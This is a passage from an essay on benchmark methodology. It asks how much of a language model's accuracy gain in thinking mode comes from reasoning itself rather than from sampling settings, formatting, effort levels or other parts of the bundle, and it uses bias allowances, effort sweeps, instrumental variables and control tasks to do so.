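The interval from 7.3 to 21.0 accounts for random error but not for differences in sampling settings, format or anything else that changes with the mode. Asking more questions would not remove the error from those differences.

Suppose the evaluator has reason to think that these other components shift the result by at most 4 points in either direction. Subtracting 4 from the lower end and adding 4 to the upper end gives an interval for reasoning of 3.3 to 25.0 points. Other allowances give other intervals:

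| Allowance either way | Interval for reasoning |
|---|---|
| None | 7.3 to 21.0 points |
| 4 points | 3.3 to 25.0 points |
| 7.3 points | 0 to 28.3 points |
| 15 points | −7.7 to 36.0 points |

The lower end reaches zero when the allowance for bias is 7.3 points. Evaluators should publish this figure so that readers who distrust the 4-point allowance can judge whether a bias that large is plausible.

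Several small tests could produce the 4-point estimate. On a model that permits it, varying the temperature and top_p with thinking off might move the score by 2 points. Regrading a sample of answers might show that grading errors favour one mode by 1 point, and differences in refusals might account for another point. Adding these effects is cautious because it assumes that they all push in the same direction.

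Such an allowance can still be too small. The temperature test covers only the thinking-off run, and the score with thinking on may respond differently. Open-weight models can provide an estimate for the thinking-on run, but their results vary widely and may not apply to the closed model. The 15 points in the table is the largest temperature effect that Hochlehnert and colleagues found in small models. The evaluator may also have left out a component, such as hidden parallel attempts or a second set of weights.

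An equal allowance in both directions can also be wrong. If the thinking-off answers contain visible working, the 14.1-point difference understates the full benefit of written reasoning, perhaps by 20 points or more. An allowance of 4 points down and 20 up would give an interval of 3.3 to 41.0 points. The evaluator can avoid this problem by claiming to measure only what a separate chain of thought adds beyond the working already in the answers.

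The widened interval is only as reliable as the 4-point allowance, which is a judgement. Calling it a 95% interval without stating that assumption would imply that the allowance was measured.

### What an effort sweep shows

On models that always think, an evaluator can still run an effort sweep by asking the same questions at several effort levels. Its main advantage is that thinking stays on throughout, so a rise in accuracy with effort can't be explained by something that changes only when thinking is switched off, such as the use of a separate non-thinking model. If accuracy rises steadily with the number of reasoning tokens, reasoning is a natural explanation.

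In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58 at low effort and 66 at max on its Intelligence Index, a combined score from several benchmarks. Output tokens rose from 13.1 million to 143.7 million, so the score rose by an average of about 2.3 points for each doubling of tokens. It rose only one point between xhigh and max, from 65 to 66.

These scores depend on the index version. In a more recent comparison by Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.1 scored highest at its xhigh setting, with 50. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current version with 65 at max effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. A curve combining the September scores with the current ones would be meaningless. The current index also includes coding and automation tasks, so both tool use and reasoning can affect the score.

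In other sweeps, scores level off or fall as effort increases. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 improved from 76.7% at low effort to 89.8% at high on a programming benchmark, but scored 88.3% at xhigh and 88.4% at max. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists a score of 97.5% at both high and max on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, where the model had little room to improve. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, its score rose from 88.3% at high to 90.4% at max.

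In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested four models on tasks such as web navigation, coding and customer service, and found that higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. This is evidence that more effort doesn't always help, but it doesn't show that reasoning did harm. If effort made no difference, chance could easily produce 15 gains and 21 ties or losses. "High" effort was also modest for the Claude models, with a thinking budget of only 4,096 tokens. Many failures had other causes, since obstacles such as broken tools or missing files appeared in roughly 40% of failed tasks on the three benchmarks whose logs the researchers examined.

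Sun and colleagues' results for Claude Sonnet 5 show how much the starting point matters:

| Benchmark | Thinking off | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 79.7% | 72.3% | 86.3% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 81.8% | 78.8% | 84.6% | 88.8% | 90.0% |
| Terminal-Bench | 75.3% | 57.3% | 64.0% | 70.8% | 75.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, corrected | 50.0% | 56.8% | 52.3% | 47.7% | 50.0% |

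On Terminal-Bench, accuracy rose 18 points from low to xhigh effort, but the model scored just as well with thinking off, so the gain may not come from reasoning. The thinking-off run probably used the default effort, high, because the researchers describe setting an effort level only when thinking was on. If so, low effort changed more than the amount of thinking, and the model may have made fewer checks or given up sooner. The fairer test would then be to compare thinking at high effort with thinking off. There, thinking added 17.0 points on AIME and 7.0 on GPQA, but the model solved four fewer of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks with thinking on. The two software benchmarks had only one run per task, so their small differences could be due to chance.

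Despite such problems, researchers often credit the whole accuracy gain from higher effort to reasoning. *OccuBench* (2026) tested agents on professional tasks, found that GPT-5.2 rose from 54.7% with no reasoning to 82.2% at xhigh effort, and concluded that "deeper reasoning directly translates to better task execution". The scores support the claim that higher effort improved results on those tasks, but they don't show how much of the 27.5-point gain came from reasoning.

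### Why effort is not a clean instrument

Correlating accuracy with the number of tokens used on each question doesn't solve this problem. Hard questions draw more tokens, which can make reasoning look harmful, as an earlier example showed. With adaptive thinking, the correlation can also overstate the benefit of reasoning. On one of Moon's AIME problems, Sonnet 5 gave wrong answers that cost less than a tenth of a cent and a right answer that cost 39 cents. The model set the amount of reasoning each time, so the correlation mixes the effect of reasoning with the effects of whatever determined that amount.

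Economists often handle such choices with an instrumental variable, which is something that changes the treatment and affects the outcome only through that change. Effort looks like a good candidate, because an evaluator can assign it at random and it usually changes the number of reasoning tokens. The Wald formula then divides the change in accuracy by the change in tokens:

Effect per reasoning token = (Aₕ − Aₗ) ÷ (Rₕ − Rₗ)

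Aₕ and Aₗ are the average accuracy at high and low effort, and Rₕ and Rₗ are the average numbers of reasoning tokens. If accuracy rises from 60% to 72% while reasoning tokens rise from 2,000 to 8,000, the formula gives 12 ÷ 6,000, or 2 points per 1,000 tokens.

This is correct only if effort affects accuracy through reasoning alone, a condition called the exclusion restriction. Claude's effort setting breaks this condition if its effects on answer text and tool calls, described earlier, also change accuracy. For example, if 5 of the 12 points come from longer answers and extra tool calls that the effort setting caused directly, the true effect of reasoning is 7 points ÷ 6,000 tokens, or about 1.2 points per 1,000 tokens, and the formula overstates it by 71%.

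The error grows when effort barely changes the amount of reasoning. If reasoning tokens rose by only 500, a direct effect of 5 points would add 10 points per 1,000 tokens to the estimate.

Experiments with agents suggest that effort changes several things at once. In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026), token use and the length of the submitted code both grew with effort, but performance improved only on some measures. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), higher effort raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's average from 3.40 to 5.00 completed tasks out of five, and failed searches became less common.

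If the effort setting improves a model's searches through its reasoning, the improvement is part of reasoning's effect and doesn't violate the exclusion restriction. It is a separate effect only if the setting makes the model search more persistently regardless of its reasoning. The scores are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell the two apart.

The assumption is most plausible for a multiple-choice test taken without tools by a model such as Claude Opus 5, whose effort setting has little reliable effect on answer length. Even then, the result is an average over the range between two effort levels, so it doesn't show what the model would score with no reasoning.

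### Control tasks

A control task is one on which reasoning should make no difference. If turning on thinking mode still raises the score, something else the mode changes probably caused the increase.

A tester can give the model each benchmark question together with its correct answer and ask it to return that answer in the required format. The model has nothing to work out, but it can still lose marks through a refusal, a formatting mistake, a cut-off response or a grading error. If, for example, it scores 95% with thinking off and 99% with thinking on, the 4-point gap suggests that the thinking-off run loses marks for reasons unrelated to reasoning.

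Subtracting those 4 points from the 14.1 would probably overcorrect. The model would otherwise get nearly every answer on the control task right, so nearly every unreadable answer lowers its score. On the real questions, it would get only about half of the affected answers right, so the same problem would lower its score by about 2 points. This control also can't detect a benefit from better tool use or hidden repeated attempts.

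Choosing control tasks because they seem easy is risky. Zhao and colleagues found large gains on some factual benchmarks even without search, so factual recall may be a poor control. Tasks that the model always gets right can't show a benefit from the rest of the bundle, because accuracy can't rise any further.

The evaluator also needs to decide in advance what counts as no difference, because a result that isn't statistically significant may come from too few questions. An equivalence test requires the whole interval to fall within a preset range. Moon's accuracy interval, −2.7 to 4.7 points, would pass with a range of ±5 points but fail with ±3. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an earlier method by Kaplan that combined such limits with a null test and a positive control, which is a change with a known effect, used to show that the test could have found a difference if there had been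 one.

Comparing types of task can also provide evidence. In Sun and colleagues' tests, going from no reasoning to low effort raised GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy from 7.3% to 89.7% on AIME, but only from 72.6% to 86.1% on GPQA. Maths should gain more if the model needs to write out intermediate results. But guessing alone scores about 25% on GPQA's four-option questions and almost nothing on AIME, so GPQA left less room for improvement. The model may also have written more visible working on one benchmark than on the other.

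If thinking mode raises accuracy by 14 points on a benchmark and by 3 on a control task, reasoning could explain the other 11. That calculation assumes the other changes that come with thinking mode help equally on both tasks, which the evaluator can't verify from the scores alone.

### Tests with privileged access

Vendors could answer many of these questions directly by using the same sampling settings in both modes, confirming that both modes use the same weights, turning off parallel attempts and replacing a chain with other text of the same length. An independent evaluator could run these tests on the vendor's computers and publish only the scores, which would keep competitors from training on the hidden chains.

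Outside evaluators already get some early access. Artificial Analysis, for example, tested Claude Fable 5.1 before its release. It also publishes a score for GPT-6 Astra with reasoning off, which customers can't reproduce with the settings in OpenAI's guide. The model scores 45 in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Non-reasoning)* and 57 at max effort in its *GPT-6 Astra*. The two scores may come from different versions of the index, so the 12-point gap is not a reliable estimate of the thinking mode's effect.

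Even with privileged access, forcing a model that always thinks to answer without thinking could produce an unfairly low score, because the model may have had little training in answering that way. A vendor could also choose a flattering benchmark, though publishing the plan in advance would reduce that risk. If the vendor might provide a system that differs from the product, the evaluator could run the standard settings on both the test system and the public API and compare the scores.

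Disclosure by vendors would help even without new experiments. Sun and colleagues ask vendors to specify what each effort level controls, including the token budget and the model's behaviour. If a vendor also confirmed that both modes used the same sampling settings, the evaluator in the worked example could cut the allowance from 4 points to 2. The interval for reasoning's contribution would then narrow from 3.3–25.0 to 5.3–23.0 points.

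### When the whole bundle is what matters

One objection to this work is that only the mode effect matters, because users can't buy reasoning on its own. Moon makes a similar point about API customers, who buy a combination of model, effort level, token limit and prompt at a particular price and date.

The objection is right for someone deciding whether to turn the mode on for work that resembles the test. In the worked example, turning it on produces 28 more right answers per 198 questions. If it adds 3 cents per question, the customer pays about 21 cents for each additional right answer. Knowing how much of the gain comes from reasoning wouldn't change that price.

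But the customer may be able to get part of the gain more cheaply. If 5 of the 14.1 points came from clearer formatting, a better prompt might gain those points with thinking turned off. The measured gain may also change if the vendor alters the bundle.

The mode effect is the wrong measure for a researcher studying how models solve problems or a safety team that plans to monitor a model's reasoning, because both need to know what the chain of thought contributes.

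### What an evaluator can claim

Every report should give the exact model name, the dates, the prompts, the limits and all the settings, including defaults. Publishing the result for each question lets others repeat the paired analysis. The table lists claims from the easiest to support to the hardest, using the worked example where possible:

| Claim | Evidence needed | What to disclose | Possible through a closed API? |
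|---|---|---|---|
| "The model scored higher with thinking on." | One run in each mode | Both scores and the number of questions | On models with an off switch |
| "Higher effort raises accuracy on this benchmark." | The same questions at two or more levels, with intervals | Every level tested; tokens, answer length and tool calls at each; time and spending limits | Yes, on most models |
| "Turning thinking on adds 14.1 points, with a 95% interval of 7.3 to 21.0." | The same questions in random order, with paired analysis | Questions right in only one mode; runs per question; refusals, cut-offs and fallbacks | On models with an off switch |
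| "Reasoning probably contributes to the gain." | A mode effect with matching tools and formats, plus control tasks | Control results; how much working the thinking-off answers contain | On models with an off switch |
| "Reasoning adds 3.3 to 25.0 points if other components shift the result by no more than 4." | The same tests, plus evidence for the allowance | The source of each part of the allowance; the tipping point of 7.3 points | On models with an off switch |
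| "Reasoning adds 14 points at these settings." | The same weights, with every other component fixed | Sampling settings, prompts, number of attempts and proof that the weights match | No, without the vendor's help |
| "The content of the chain produces the gain." | Chains of equal length with different text | The replacement text and the score with no chain | No, without the vendor's help |
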